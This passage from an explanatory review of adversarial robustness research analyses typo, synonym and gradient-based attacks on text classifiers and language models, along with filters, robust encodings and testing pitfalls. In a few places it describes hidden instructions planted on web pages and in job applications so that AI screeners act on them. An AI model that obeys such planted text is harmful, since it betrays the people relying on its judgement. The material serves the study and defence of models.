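Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get a better response when they are fluent. Such attackers therefore still value naturalness and give it up only when it conflicts with getting the message through. But they can't give up validity, because a message that no longer insults or advertises is useless to them.

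Some text has no human reader. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), researchers searched live web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems. They found hundreds of pages where the formatting hid the instructions from visitors but left them in the code that software reads. An attacker who hides text this way could use gibberish as easily as English. However, the counts cover only where the text was and whether people could see it, so they are not evidence that anyone used gradients to write it.

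A person may also read the text after the machine has acted on it. Gilmer and colleagues consider a forged cheque that makes a cash machine read a larger amount than is written on it. A bank teller who compares the cheque's image with the transaction will reverse the transaction, and will do so sooner if the amounts plainly differ. So even an attack on an automatic system may need to get past a human reader later.

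Where a human reader matters, gibberish and conspicuous triggers aren't plausible attacks, but gradient-based examples can still be, because readers in the HotFlip tests and those by Gil and colleagues understood nearly all the altered texts.

### Premise 3: simple filters remove such text

Zhang and colleagues argue that invalid words and broken syntax are hard to use against a real system because people and grammar checkers easily spot them. A spelling checker would flag "xuxks", but it would also flag "beuatiful", which someone may have typed by accident or found by exhaustive search. If being easy to spot makes gradient-chosen typos implausible, the same applies to typos from any other source.

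A filter for improbable text is a better answer to gibberish. It uses a language model to calculate the text's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the words hard to predict:

```
perplexity = exp( − average over i of  log p(w_i | w_1, ..., w_(i−1)) )
```

Here w_i is the i-th token and p is the probability the language model assigns to it given the preceding tokens. The filter rejects a text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

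Suppose a sentence has four tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, which gives a perplexity of 10. If an attacker replaces the last token with one whose probability is 0.00001, the perplexity rises to 100, and a filter with a threshold of 50 rejects the sentence.

In practice, this filter can make two kinds of error. It can reject harmless text, since a sentence that ends in a rare surname could also have a perplexity of 100. Part numbers, slang, mixed languages and English learners' mistakes pose the same risk. It can also miss attacks in longer texts, where a single edit has little effect on the average. In a message of 40 tokens with a perplexity of 10, the same replacement raises the perplexity only to about 12.6 if the other probabilities stay the same, so the filter would let the message through.

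The operator can lower the threshold, but honest messages usually far outnumber attacks. If a service receives 1,000 altered messages and 100,000 honest ones, a filter that rejects 90% of the altered messages and 1% of the honest ones stops 900 attacks but also blocks 1,000 honest messages. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email does more harm than receiving one piece of spam, and that designers of spam filters already allow for this.

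Perplexity also isn't a reliable sign of tampering. Chen and colleagues found that ROCKET's crude edits scored as more fluent on perplexity than the output of attacks designed to produce fluent text. They suspect that language models have been trained on so much informal social media text that they no longer assign low probability to broken-up words and stray punctuation. Sultana and colleagues found that perplexity checks also miss fluent rewrites.

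An attacker who knows about the filter can add it to the search as a constraint:

```
find x' such that   f(x') ≠ y   and   perplexity(x') ≤ threshold
```

Gradient search over whole prompts handles this second condition poorly, as Nando Tezoh and colleagues found when they added a term for fluency. Filters are therefore a real obstacle to the gradient-based examples that people find least plausible, but a much weaker one to attacks that change a few letters in an ordinary message.

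### Premise 4: attackers have cheaper means

An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues show a photograph of a stop sign knocked over by a person or the wind, in response to researchers who often imagine an attacker altering the sign so subtly that only the car misreads it.

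The equivalent for text may be to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and hope that the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If a filter misses 2% of spam and its errors are independent, a spammer who writes 50 different messages has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one delivered.

Simple edits are the next easiest option. The table shows how often each attack changed a BERT classifier's answer in Chen and colleagues' tests, with the average number of queries in brackets. The attacks had access only to the classifier's decisions.

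| Texts | TextFooler | BERTAttack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 0.2% (962) | 2.2% (4,336) | 1.1% (60) |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.1% (682) | 1.4% (2,955) | 6.5% (57) |
| Amazon beauty reviews | 9.0% (740) | 43.0% (1,625) | 38.7% (219) |
| Reviews, real and computer-generated | 18.2% (360) | 94.6% (401) | 97.2% (37) |
| Offensive tweets | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 12.5% (202) | 40.4% (451) | 64.2% (79) |

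ROCKET usually matched or beat the more elaborate attacks with far fewer queries. DeepWordBug, which also changes characters, beat it on the offensive tweets when it could make more edits (85.4%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to TextFooler, which normally relies on the classifier's scores. More importantly, none of these attacks uses gradients, so the table shows that simple edits often suffice but not whether gradients would help.

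In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) tested a word-level attack that estimates gradients from a model's outputs. The estimates didn't improve the attack under the usual constraints on meaning and grammar, and helped only slightly without them. Simple rules that picked similar words without consulting the model did well in both settings and needed about a tenth of the queries. Gradients are most useful when the attacker has many options, and strict constraints leave few.

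The results are different for character flips, which offer many options. In tests by Gil and colleagues, random flipping needed about ten times as many changes as the distilled attack, and a comment with 56 wrong letters may be hard to read. The 2025 malware detection study also found that the gradient identified the important positions well, so testing more candidates soon added little success.

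The number of queries is only one measure of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. If time matters more than queries, the third-place team's attack may have been the better one. SpacePhish, a project on the same kind of attack, argues that simple changes are likely to be much more common in reality than gradient-based ones, because almost anyone can make them.

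Automation changes this calculation, since a program costs a lot to set up and very little to run again. If F is the cost of setting up an attack, c the cost of each attempt, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and N the number of attempts, then:

```
cost per success = (F + N·c) / (N·p)
```

In an example with invented figures, a person who misspells words by hand has no setup cost, spends 50 cents' worth of time on each message and succeeds 20% of the time, so each success costs $2.50. A gradient-based program costs $2,000 to set up and a tenth of a cent per message, and succeeds 40% of the time. Each success then costs about $50 over 100 messages and about 50 cents over 10,000. The two methods cost the same per success at roughly 2,000 messages, or at about 50 messages if ready-made code reduces the setup cost to $50.

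Much of the work of setting up a gradient-based attack has required expertise, which is becoming easier to obtain. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help devised white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

But automation makes the alternatives cheaper too. Anyone can ask a language model to reword a message, and the rewrites that Bethany and colleagues tested used no gradients and cost 30 to 50 cents per claim. Cheaper gradient attacks will displace other methods only where those methods fail or the attacker needs very many successes. Automation therefore weakens the argument that gradient attacks are too expensive, but not the argument that most attackers don't need them.

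### What attackers have used so far

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found evasion techniques that have existed for decades. They conclude that real attackers use simple tactics, but when they ask whether any attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

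The caution is justified because the phishing sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and a very successful attack would have produced a wrong classification with high confidence. An operator who finds "mooP" in a blocked message also cannot tell whether a gradient produced it. We would expect a lack of known cases if attackers never used gradients, but also, to some extent, if a few used them quietly.

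Published lists of real-world attacks don't settle the question either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases drawn mainly from a catalogue by MITRE, an American non-profit. A recurring problem is that academics carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against a working product. Such cases show that the attack is possible but leave it unclear who else would want to carry it out. The attack by Gil and colleagues on Perspective is of this kind.

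Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does little to change how plausible gradient-based attacks seem. The 2026 paper on network intrusion still reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients, though it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than a new search. Recent, real examples of hidden instructions on web pages show that people write text for machines alone, but not that anyone needs a gradient to do so.

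Rare attacks can still justify a defence, depending on its price. Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers. If a defence gains g points of accuracy on those inputs and loses l points on all the others, it pays off when

```
q > l / (l + g)
```

If a defence loses 5 points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains 40 on attacked ones, attackers would have to send more than 11% of the inputs for it to reduce total errors. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which the figure is 7.1%. The formula counts all errors equally, so a defender who fears one disastrous error more than many small ones would accept a lower share.

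### Disagreement over what is realistic

Researchers use "realistic" in incompatible ways. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) classify the synonym attacks TextFooler and PWWS as realistic and the typos of DeepWordBug as unrealistic. They call an attack realistic if it meets the four constraints of Morris and colleagues on meaning, grammar, overlap and suspicion. They also report that a proofreading tool filtered out far more of the typos than of the synonyms.

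Chen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They say real attackers use character changes most, because these are easy to make, and that synonym attacks rarely happen outside research. Their evidence comes from examples of real users' messages and practitioners' experience, but they don't count how often each kind of attack occurs.

Dyrmishi and colleagues judge an attack by whether its text would pass inspection, while Chen and colleagues judge it by whether anyone would bother to write it. Dyrmishi and colleagues' classification is doubtful even by their own standard, since Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's examples often broke the constraints they are supposed to meet. Le and colleagues offer a third standard by building their attack from spellings that people have already used online.

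None of these standards involves gradients. If a gradient search picks "dummb" from a list of spellings that people have used, the result is realistic by the standard of Le and colleagues and probably by that of Chen and colleagues. Dyrmishi and colleagues would call it unrealistic whether a gradient search picked it or a person typed it.

### A spammer, a seller and a screening system

A spammer can write any message that sells the product. The mail provider keeps its filter private, but the spammer could train a substitute on public collections of spam and hope that messages that get past the substitute also get past the real filter. Recipients have to understand the message and preferably trust it, which rules out gibberish. The provider can't filter improbable text strictly without blocking too much legitimate mail, so a few gradient-chosen typos might get past that check.

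The strongest reason to doubt this attack is that the spammer has easier options, including writing a different message. In Chen and colleagues' tests, every attack did worse on spam than on the other tasks, succeeding at most 6.5% of the time. Using gradients might help where simple edits fail so often, but the message would still have to pass any checks the provider makes beyond its wording. Only someone who sends spam in very large volumes would have much reason to try.

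A **seller** who alters fake reviews to get past a detector needs customers to believe them, so human readers matter much more here than they do for a spammer. A typo or two may even help a review seem genuine, but a trigger made of unrelated words would make it unconvincing. The seller probably can't see the marketplace's detector and may lose the account after a few failed attempts, so it makes sense to develop the attack on a substitute model first.

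But simple edits already do well on this task. ROCKET succeeded on 97.2% of texts in the collection that includes computer-generated reviews, with 37 queries on average. A seller who needs a few dozen reviews can also ask a language model to write new ones. Gradient-based typos would work in principle, but the seller would gain little from them.

The third case is a **document that only an automated system reads**, such as a job application that a language model scores before any person sees it. Even gibberish could be useful at that stage because it doesn't have to convince a person. If the employer's software runs on an open-weight model, the applicant can compute gradients on a private copy. The applicant gets only one try, so guessing and waiting for a reply, which works well for spammers, wouldn't help. But they can run as many search steps as they need on the private copy before applying.

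Filters are more of a threat to this attack than to the other two, because a long run of gibberish would stand out even in a document full of names and abbreviations. A person might also notice the gibberish, since somebody will probably open the file if the employer invites the applicant to an interview. The applicant could more easily start by hiding a plain-English instruction in the document, as people already do on web pages. A gradient-based attack becomes attractive if the system has learned to ignore such instructions.

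## What each kind of attack reveals about robustness

An attack can be a good test of a model even if nobody would use it outside a laboratory. But a model's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and a weak search can leave that bound far above the true value.

### How loose the upper bound can be

Jones and colleagues allowed one typo per word, which gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 versions. The film reviews in their tests averaged about 10⁹⁷ versions each. Their attack tried very few of these. It altered one word at a time, tested no more typos of each word than the word has letters, and kept the five most damaging versions of the text at each step.

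Even this limited search reduced BERT's average accuracy over six tasks to 6.6%, so a better attack could lower it only slightly further. When Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser processed the input before BERT, accuracy under the attack was 35.3%, so robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 35.3%.

### Robust encodings

If most of the misspelled versions of a text produce the same input to the classifier, a program can check them all. Jones and colleagues designed a defence around this idea, which they call robust encodings. It works as follows:

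1. A program takes 100,000 common English words and groups them into clusters, mostly of words that share a typo.
2. It replaces every word in a text with the most common word in its cluster.
3. If a string isn't in the vocabulary, the program treats it as a typo of the most common word it could have come from, and replaces it with that word's encoding.
4. If the string isn't a typo of any known word, the program replaces it with a placeholder.
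5. BERT trains on the replaced text and later classifies new texts in the same form.

The clusters have to balance stability and fidelity. Stability means that a word and its typos produce as few different encodings as possible. Fidelity means that different words keep different encodings, so the classifier can still tell them apart.

The string "aet" shows the conflict because it could be "at" with an added letter or "abet" with a missing one. The program encodes it as "at", which is far more common. If the two words are in separate clusters, no typo in "at" has any effect, but an attacker can make the program encode "abet" as "at" by dropping the "b". Putting both words in one cluster prevents this, but the classifier then can't distinguish them even when they are spelled correctly.

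Jones and colleagues score a set of clusters with these formulas:

```
stability = − sum over words w of  frequency(w) × number of encodings that w and its typos can produce
fidelity  = − sum over words w of  frequency(w) × squared distance from w to the average of its cluster
score     = γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability
```

Each word here is a one-hot vector, and common words count for more in the cluster's average. The researchers set γ to 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on the film reviews they used for tuning.

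In a hypothetical three-word vocabulary, "at" has a frequency of 70%, "about" 29% and "abet" 1%. "Abet" shares typos with both other words ("aet" with "at" and "abot" with "about"), but "at" and "about" share none.

| Clusters | Stability | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words together | −1.00 | −0.426 | −0.828 |
| Each word alone | −1.02 | 0 | −0.714 |
| "At" alone, "about" with "abet" | −1.01 | −0.019 | −0.713 |

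The first option is the most stable, but it scores worst because it merges two common words. The last option, which merges "abet" with "about", scores slightly better than keeping all three words apart. It removes one of the attacker's choices and loses little fidelity, because "abet" is rare.

The table below compares the average results over the six tasks for two forms of the defence and three other systems. The first form puts all words linked by a chain of shared typos into one cluster, and the second uses the score above.

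| System | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under the limited attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | at most 12.2% |
| BERT with word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | at most 35.3% |
| Robust encodings, maximum stability | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Robust encodings, balanced | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The robust accuracies in the last two rows are exact. For 66% of the film reviews, every allowed combination of typos led to the same balanced encoding, so one test covered them all. In another task that share was 25%, but there were still usually few enough encodings to test each one.

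The balanced encodings' standard accuracy is 10.1 points lower than plain BERT's, but only 2.1 points lower than the word recogniser's. Under typo attacks of this strength, their accuracy is at least 64.7 points higher than plain BERT's. By the break-even formula in the previous section, they would reduce total errors if such attacks made up more than about 13.5% of inputs. Few services receive that many, so the defence makes most sense where one successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary error.

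The guarantee covers only one typo per word, with the first and last letters unchanged. It doesn't cover synonyms or added sentences.

### Guarantees without exhaustive testing

Other methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate the most that a single inserted, deleted or replaced character can change the gap between a classifier's scores for two labels. If G is that maximum, the label is safe from

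```
k = (score of the correct label − score of the runner-up) / G,  rounded down
```

character edits. Suppose the correct label scores 3.1, the runner-up 1.4, and G is 0.8 for every pair of labels. The gap is 1.7 and k is 2. Two edits can close at most 1.6 of the gap, so the label can't change, but a third edit might change it.

On a collection of news items, this method certified 38.80% accuracy against any single edit and 13.93% against any two. The true robust accuracy may be much higher, because the calculation assumes the worst case in every layer of the network and multiplies the results. So far the method applies only to convolutional classifiers, an older and simpler design than BERT. For most models in current use, researchers have only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which they get by attacking the model.

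### Broken tokens

One suspected reason models fail on typos is that a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared replacing a character with deleting a word in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

They also trained four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. One of them, CANINE, takes single characters as input, so a typo can't break up its tokens. CANINE kept 70% of its score when 10% of the characters were replaced at random, while the three subword models kept 49% to 55%. When the researchers deleted 10% of the words instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%. Character input therefore helped only with character errors, as one would expect if broken tokens cause part of the damage.

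Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenisers with more whole-word tokens tend to be less robust to typos. A typo in a word represented by a single token removes that token, while a word already split into several tokens often keeps some of them.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who inserted extra characters after every character of mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems with one letter "A" after each character, fewer than it solved with two. The tokeniser had been merging many of the single "A"s with neighbouring letters. When the researchers forced it to treat every character as a separate token, the model no longer did worse with one "A" than with two. The text was the same under both tokenisations, so the difference must have come from the tokens.

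However, broken tokens are only part of the explanation; what information is lost also matters. The same researchers found that large models can read ordinary problems one character at a time. Tao and colleagues also report that deleting a word shifts a model's representation of the sentence about three times as much as a character edit that changes the same number of tokens.

CANINE's advantage on random typos may also not extend to typos chosen by an attacker. Character input gives an attacker more distinct inputs to try, and Pruthi and colleagues used this to explain the poor results of their own character-level classifier.

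### Dependence on a few words

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks, some of them gradient-based, that alter only the words that most affect the model's output. When such an attack succeeds with one or two edits, the model's answer evidently depended on the edited words.

Depending on one word is not always a weakness. People also need "tedious" to classify the review "a tedious film". The model is at fault only if people can still recover the word, as they can with "inspird" and most of the other single typos that Sun and colleagues chose using gradients. These typos did far more damage than typos in low-gradient words, which is good evidence that a small part of each review determined the model's answer.

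A synonym attack is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because the new word often has a different meaning. TextFooler can also misidentify important words, because it tests each word by deleting it, and the model's score may fall only because the remaining sentence is odd.

A model could resist every typo and still be fooled by added sentences like those of AddSent, which leave the words it needs unchanged.

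### Rare word sequences

Word-swapping attacks may work because they produce phrases that the model has seldom seen. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested this with sequences of n neighbouring words, known as n-grams. They counted how often each sequence in a text occurs in the classifier's training data and averaged the counts:

```
frequency of text x = average over i of  count( x_i, x_(i+1), ..., x_(i+n−1) )
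```

The study ran six attacks on three kinds of classifier. Five of them, including TextFooler and PWWS, use no gradients, and the sixth is a version of HotFlip that swaps words for synonyms. The table shows how the average frequency changed in the successful examples.

| Sequence length | Became rarer | Stayed the same | Became more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.27% | 0.75% | 7.98% |
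| 2 words | 93.51% | 2.58% | 3.92% |
| 3 words | 87.29% | 10.55% | 2.17% |
| 4 words | 72.56% | 26.24% | 1.21% |

Word-pair frequencies in the training data can help detect a substitution that single-word frequencies miss. In one review, an attack replaced "impressed", which occurred 6 times in the training data, with "stunning", which occurred 22 times. But the pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occurred. Frequency is less useful for longer sequences, because many sequences in the original reviews never occur in the training data either.

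These percentages alone don't prove that rarity causes the errors. Replacing a word in a common phrase usually makes the phrase rarer, whether or not the classifier then fails. "Will be stunning by" is also bad English, so the example could equally support the complaint that synonym attacks produce poor text.

Lu and colleagues therefore made random swaps, without attacking the model. The classifiers did worse on texts that had become rarer than on texts that had become more common. This is better evidence, although the rarer texts may also have contained more swaps that damaged the meaning.

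The researchers then tested whether word counts could replace gradients in training classifiers to resist attacks. They adapted a method that, during training, replaces each word's vector with a weighted mixture of its synonyms' vectors. The usual version uses the gradient to put more weight on synonyms that raise the loss. The researchers' version puts more weight on synonyms that make the text rarer. The table gives average accuracy under three synonym attacks, across the same three kinds of classifier.

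| Training | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.7% | 59.1% |
| Guided by gradients | 68.2% | 86.1% |
| Guided by counts of single words | 67.8% | 84.4% |
| Guided by counts of word pairs | 69.3% | 85.5% |

Training with pair counts worked about as well as training with gradients, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered film reviews less. The convolutional classifier's accuracy on these reviews fell from 88.7% to 83.8% with gradients, but only to 87.6% with pair counts. Rare phrases therefore seem to be a large part of what synonym attacks exploit. Both kinds of training also show the classifier many synonyms it wouldn't otherwise see, which may account for some of the gain however the program chooses the weights.

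### Sensitivity to particular replacements

Gradient-based searches can measure how much a model's output depends on which replacement is made at a given position. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The attack, based on HotFlip, picked random positions in a text. At each position, it used the gradient to list 50 promising tokens, calculated the real loss for each, and kept the token with the highest loss. The researchers then made a second version with random tokens in the same positions.

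The table shows GPT-2's loss and how much of its continuation changed, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Its loss on the unaltered text was 3.92.

| Model | Positions attacked | Loss: HotFlip | Loss: random | Change in output: HotFlip | Change in output: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5% | 5.38 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | 30% | 11.03 | 8.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 4.48 | 3.92 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
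| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30% | 9.80 | 8.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

All six models did worse with the chosen tokens. Because the positions were the same, the difference must come from the replacements. The change in output is a safer measure than the loss, because the loss covers every token in the text, including the inserted ones. An unlikely token therefore raises the loss even if the model handles the rest of the text normally.

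Much of the extra damage in the table came from testing candidate tokens on the model rather than from the gradient itself. When the attack considered only the token with the best gradient estimate, GPT-2's loss at 30% was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it was 11.65. Testing 50 random tokens at each position might have come close to that, but the experiment didn't include this comparison. The results do show that these models can do much worse than they do under random noise, though the harmful inputs may not be readable, since the attack could use any token in the vocabulary.

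In the same study, a 5% rate of keyboard typos changed GPT-2's output by 0.51, compared with 0.18 for random tokens. These figures are not directly comparable because the typo rate applies to characters and the token rate to tokens. If each letter has a 5% chance of a typo, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one. Typos therefore look worse partly because they affect far more words.

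### Does hardening carry over to other attacks?

If two attacks exploit the same weakness, training a model on one should help against the other. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this in the study that classified DeepWordBug's typos as unrealistic and TextFooler's synonyms as realistic. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, once on unaltered text, then four more times on examples from one of the two attacks. They then attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS, a synonym attack they hadn't used in training.

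| Texts | Trained on | Standard accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Unaltered text only | 83.68% | 5.49% | 12.22% |
| | Typos | 83.40% | 9.34% | 19.57% |
| | Synonyms | 80.49% | 17.72% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | Unaltered text only | 81.04% | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| | Typos | 77.11% | 19.20% | 28.01% |
| | Synonyms | 78.47% | 43.21% | 44.95% |
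| News topics | Unaltered text only | 89.60% | 16.07% | 32.37% |
| | Typos | 89.80% | 17.29% | 39.87% |
| | Synonyms | 89.90% | 26.14% | 45.72% |

Training on typos improved robustness every time, but less than training on synonyms. Against PWWS, it produced 36% to 56% of the gain from training on TextFooler's synonym examples. Against TextFooler, it produced 12% to 31%, though that comparison favours the model trained on TextFooler. The gain from typos was still smaller with four times as many typo examples.

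A second experiment, reported by Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, supports this. They used the same film reviews to train DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, to resist attacks. They also tried adding gradient-chosen noise to the token vectors, which produces vectors that don't correspond to any real text.

| Training | Unaltered text | DeepWordBug (typos) | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
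|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 20.11% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 31.39% |
| With typo examples | 87.12% | 37.43% | 22.36% | 26.11% | 34.74% |
| With gradient-chosen noise | 88.24% | 26.05% | 19.92% | 26.70% | 33.65% |

Training on typos gained 17 points against typos and 3 to 6 against the three attacks that change words. Training on gradient-chosen noise gained 2 to 6 points against all four attacks, and helped as much against PWWS as training on typos did. Training examples can help against an attack they don't resemble, but they help most against a similar one.

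Other studies of adversarial training report mixed results. Training on HotFlip's flips worked well against those same flips, but Morris and colleagues found no significant benefit from retraining BERT on synonym attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that training on random tokens also protected language models against a gradient-based token search, and that small models gained more than large ones. The researchers suspect that small models detect attacks with simple rules, which they can learn from a few examples of strange text.

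Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that rank search results or grade a chatbot's answers. Their attacks included small typos and word edits, HotFlip, and inserted sentences. Hardening models against word and token edits did not protect them well against inserted content. Combining several kinds of training could protect a model better than any single kind, even against the attack that the single kind targeted.

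### Why typos gave only partial protection

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute their result to where the examples lie in the model's internal space. DistilBERT's last layer represents each text as a vector, and they compared the vectors of typo and synonym examples in three ways.

- **Direction:** Both attacks moved a text in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity was 0.89 for film reviews and 0.92 for tweets, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction.
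- **Distance:** Both moved it about equally far. The researchers divided the distance moved by the distance to the nearest correctly classified text with the other label. For film reviews, this gave 0.90 for typos and 0.84 for synonyms.
- **Coverage:** The synonym examples were more spread out. For positive film reviews, their distances from the centre of the group added up to 71.7% more than those of the typo examples.

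On this account, typos help because they move texts in the same direction as synonyms do, but they reach only part of the region where synonym attacks succeed. More typos would mostly cover the same part again, which would explain why quadrupling their number didn't help.

The explanation is plausible, but the measure of coverage adds up the distances instead of averaging them, so an attack with more successful examples scores higher even if those examples are no more spread out. For inoffensive tweets, synonyms scored only 6% higher than typos. A stronger test would be to choose typos that cover more of the space and see whether they protect the model better.

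In one case from the same study, training on unrealistic examples was enough to defend models against a realistic attack. The models detect malicious network traffic from numbers, such as counts of bytes and connections, that must agree with one another. A gradient-based attack called PGD changed these numbers without keeping them consistent, and none of its examples could have been real traffic. Models hardened on those examples correctly classified every example from the realistic attack. Before hardening, accuracy under that attack was 0%, 84.85% and 70.84% on the three collections of traffic.

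Realism therefore doesn't determine whether training examples help. The researchers again point to similar directions and distances, but the distances differed about fourfold in two of the three datasets. Models are also easier to harden against changes in numbers than against changes in text, where an attack has to switch from one word to another.

Typos are not necessarily a minor threat. Dyrmishi and colleagues supported the label "unrealistic" with a proofreading tool that filtered out 87.4% of the successful typo examples and 7.31% of the synonym ones. That is a good reason to run a spelling checker before the classifier, but an attacker who can test typos against the checker will use the 12.6% that get through. The word recogniser's 35.3% accuracy also shows how much a stronger attack can weaken this kind of defence.

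### False signs of robustness

A model can also score well because something about it interferes with the attack's search for adversarial examples. Raina and colleagues found that this happens when a classifier's confidence is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives a label a probability of 80%.

Classifiers compute a raw score for each label and convert the scores into probabilities:

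```
probability of label c = exp(score_c / T) / sum over all labels i of  exp(score_i / T)
```

The temperature, T, is normally 1. A very low T pushes the highest probability towards 100%, and a very high T makes all labels about equally likely. Neither changes which label is most likely, so the classifier gives the same answers.

Suppose a model scores a review 3.0 for positive and 1.0 for negative. At temperature T = 1, the probability of positive is 88.1%. When TextFooler deletes the word "great", the scores become 2.5 and 1.3, and the probability falls to 76.9%. TextFooler uses this drop to rank "great" as important. At T = 0.05, both probabilities are so close to 100% that a 32-bit floating-point number stores each as exactly 1. Deleting "great" then causes no measurable drop, so TextFooler cannot rank words by importance and its search is little better than guesswork.

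An ordinary DeBERTa model was 17.82% accurate under TextFooler. Lowering the temperature raised its accuracy to 54.35%, though it didn't change the model's answer to any text. An attacker who can see the raw scores can undo this by choosing a new temperature that makes the probabilities fit a set of labelled texts. Raina and colleagues did so, ran the attack again, and gave the resulting examples to the overconfident model. Its accuracy fell back to 17.82%.

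Some training methods cause the same problem by accident. One hardening method, designed to find better directions for updating the model, seemed to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.54%, but the figure was 18.36% after recalibration. Running only the standard attack would have suggested a threefold improvement. The researchers traced the apparent gain to a step that rescales gradients during training, which made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every answer.

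This illusion affects gradient-based attacks as well as those that query a model for its scores, because near-constant probabilities also have near-zero gradients. The perfect results for network traffic should be checked for the same problem, since the realistic attack in that experiment also used gradients. Exhaustive search is not affected because it needs only the classifier's predicted labels, which is one reason to trust the exact figures for robust encodings.

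Training a model at a high temperature can improve its robustness. With T = 200 during training, accuracy after recalibration rose from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, while standard accuracy fell by one point. The accuracies under attack are still upper bounds, but miscalibrated confidence no longer inflates them.

### Testing large language models

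The same problems affect tests of larger models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that automatic attacks on language models are weaker than attacks written by people, so current results overestimate robustness. White-box attacks could usually break an undefended image model completely, whatever its size. Gradient search is much harder on text, so a low success rate may reflect that difficulty rather than robustness.

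Tamber and colleagues found that small search budgets made their models look more robust than they were. Their attacks tested 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 altered versions of one text. TextFooler, by contrast, used 166 queries on a short film review. A real attacker may be more likely to run a search of that size, but testing with so few queries shows less about a model's worst case.

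Even heavy damage to a text is a weak test of robustness if it isn't chosen to cause errors. Zhuo and colleagues inserted a randomly chosen invisible control character after every character of a mathematics problem. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, and was still 70.6% with three invisible characters after each original one. Qwen3-30B, with reasoning on, fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character and to 2.2% with three. These examples are valid because people see no change, but the invisible characters were chosen at random, so a search could find more damaging ones.

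The prompt also affects measured robustness. With reasoning off and one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems. Telling it to remove the noise raised this to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. The first score therefore understated the model's ability to read the damaged text.

Hardening can also help larger models against ordinary noise. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on noisy film reviews, adjusting about 0.5% of its parameters. Its accuracy improved by 5% at a noise rate of 10% and by 19% at a rate of 30%, and did not change on unaltered reviews. The noise was random, so the gain may not extend to typos chosen by an attacker.
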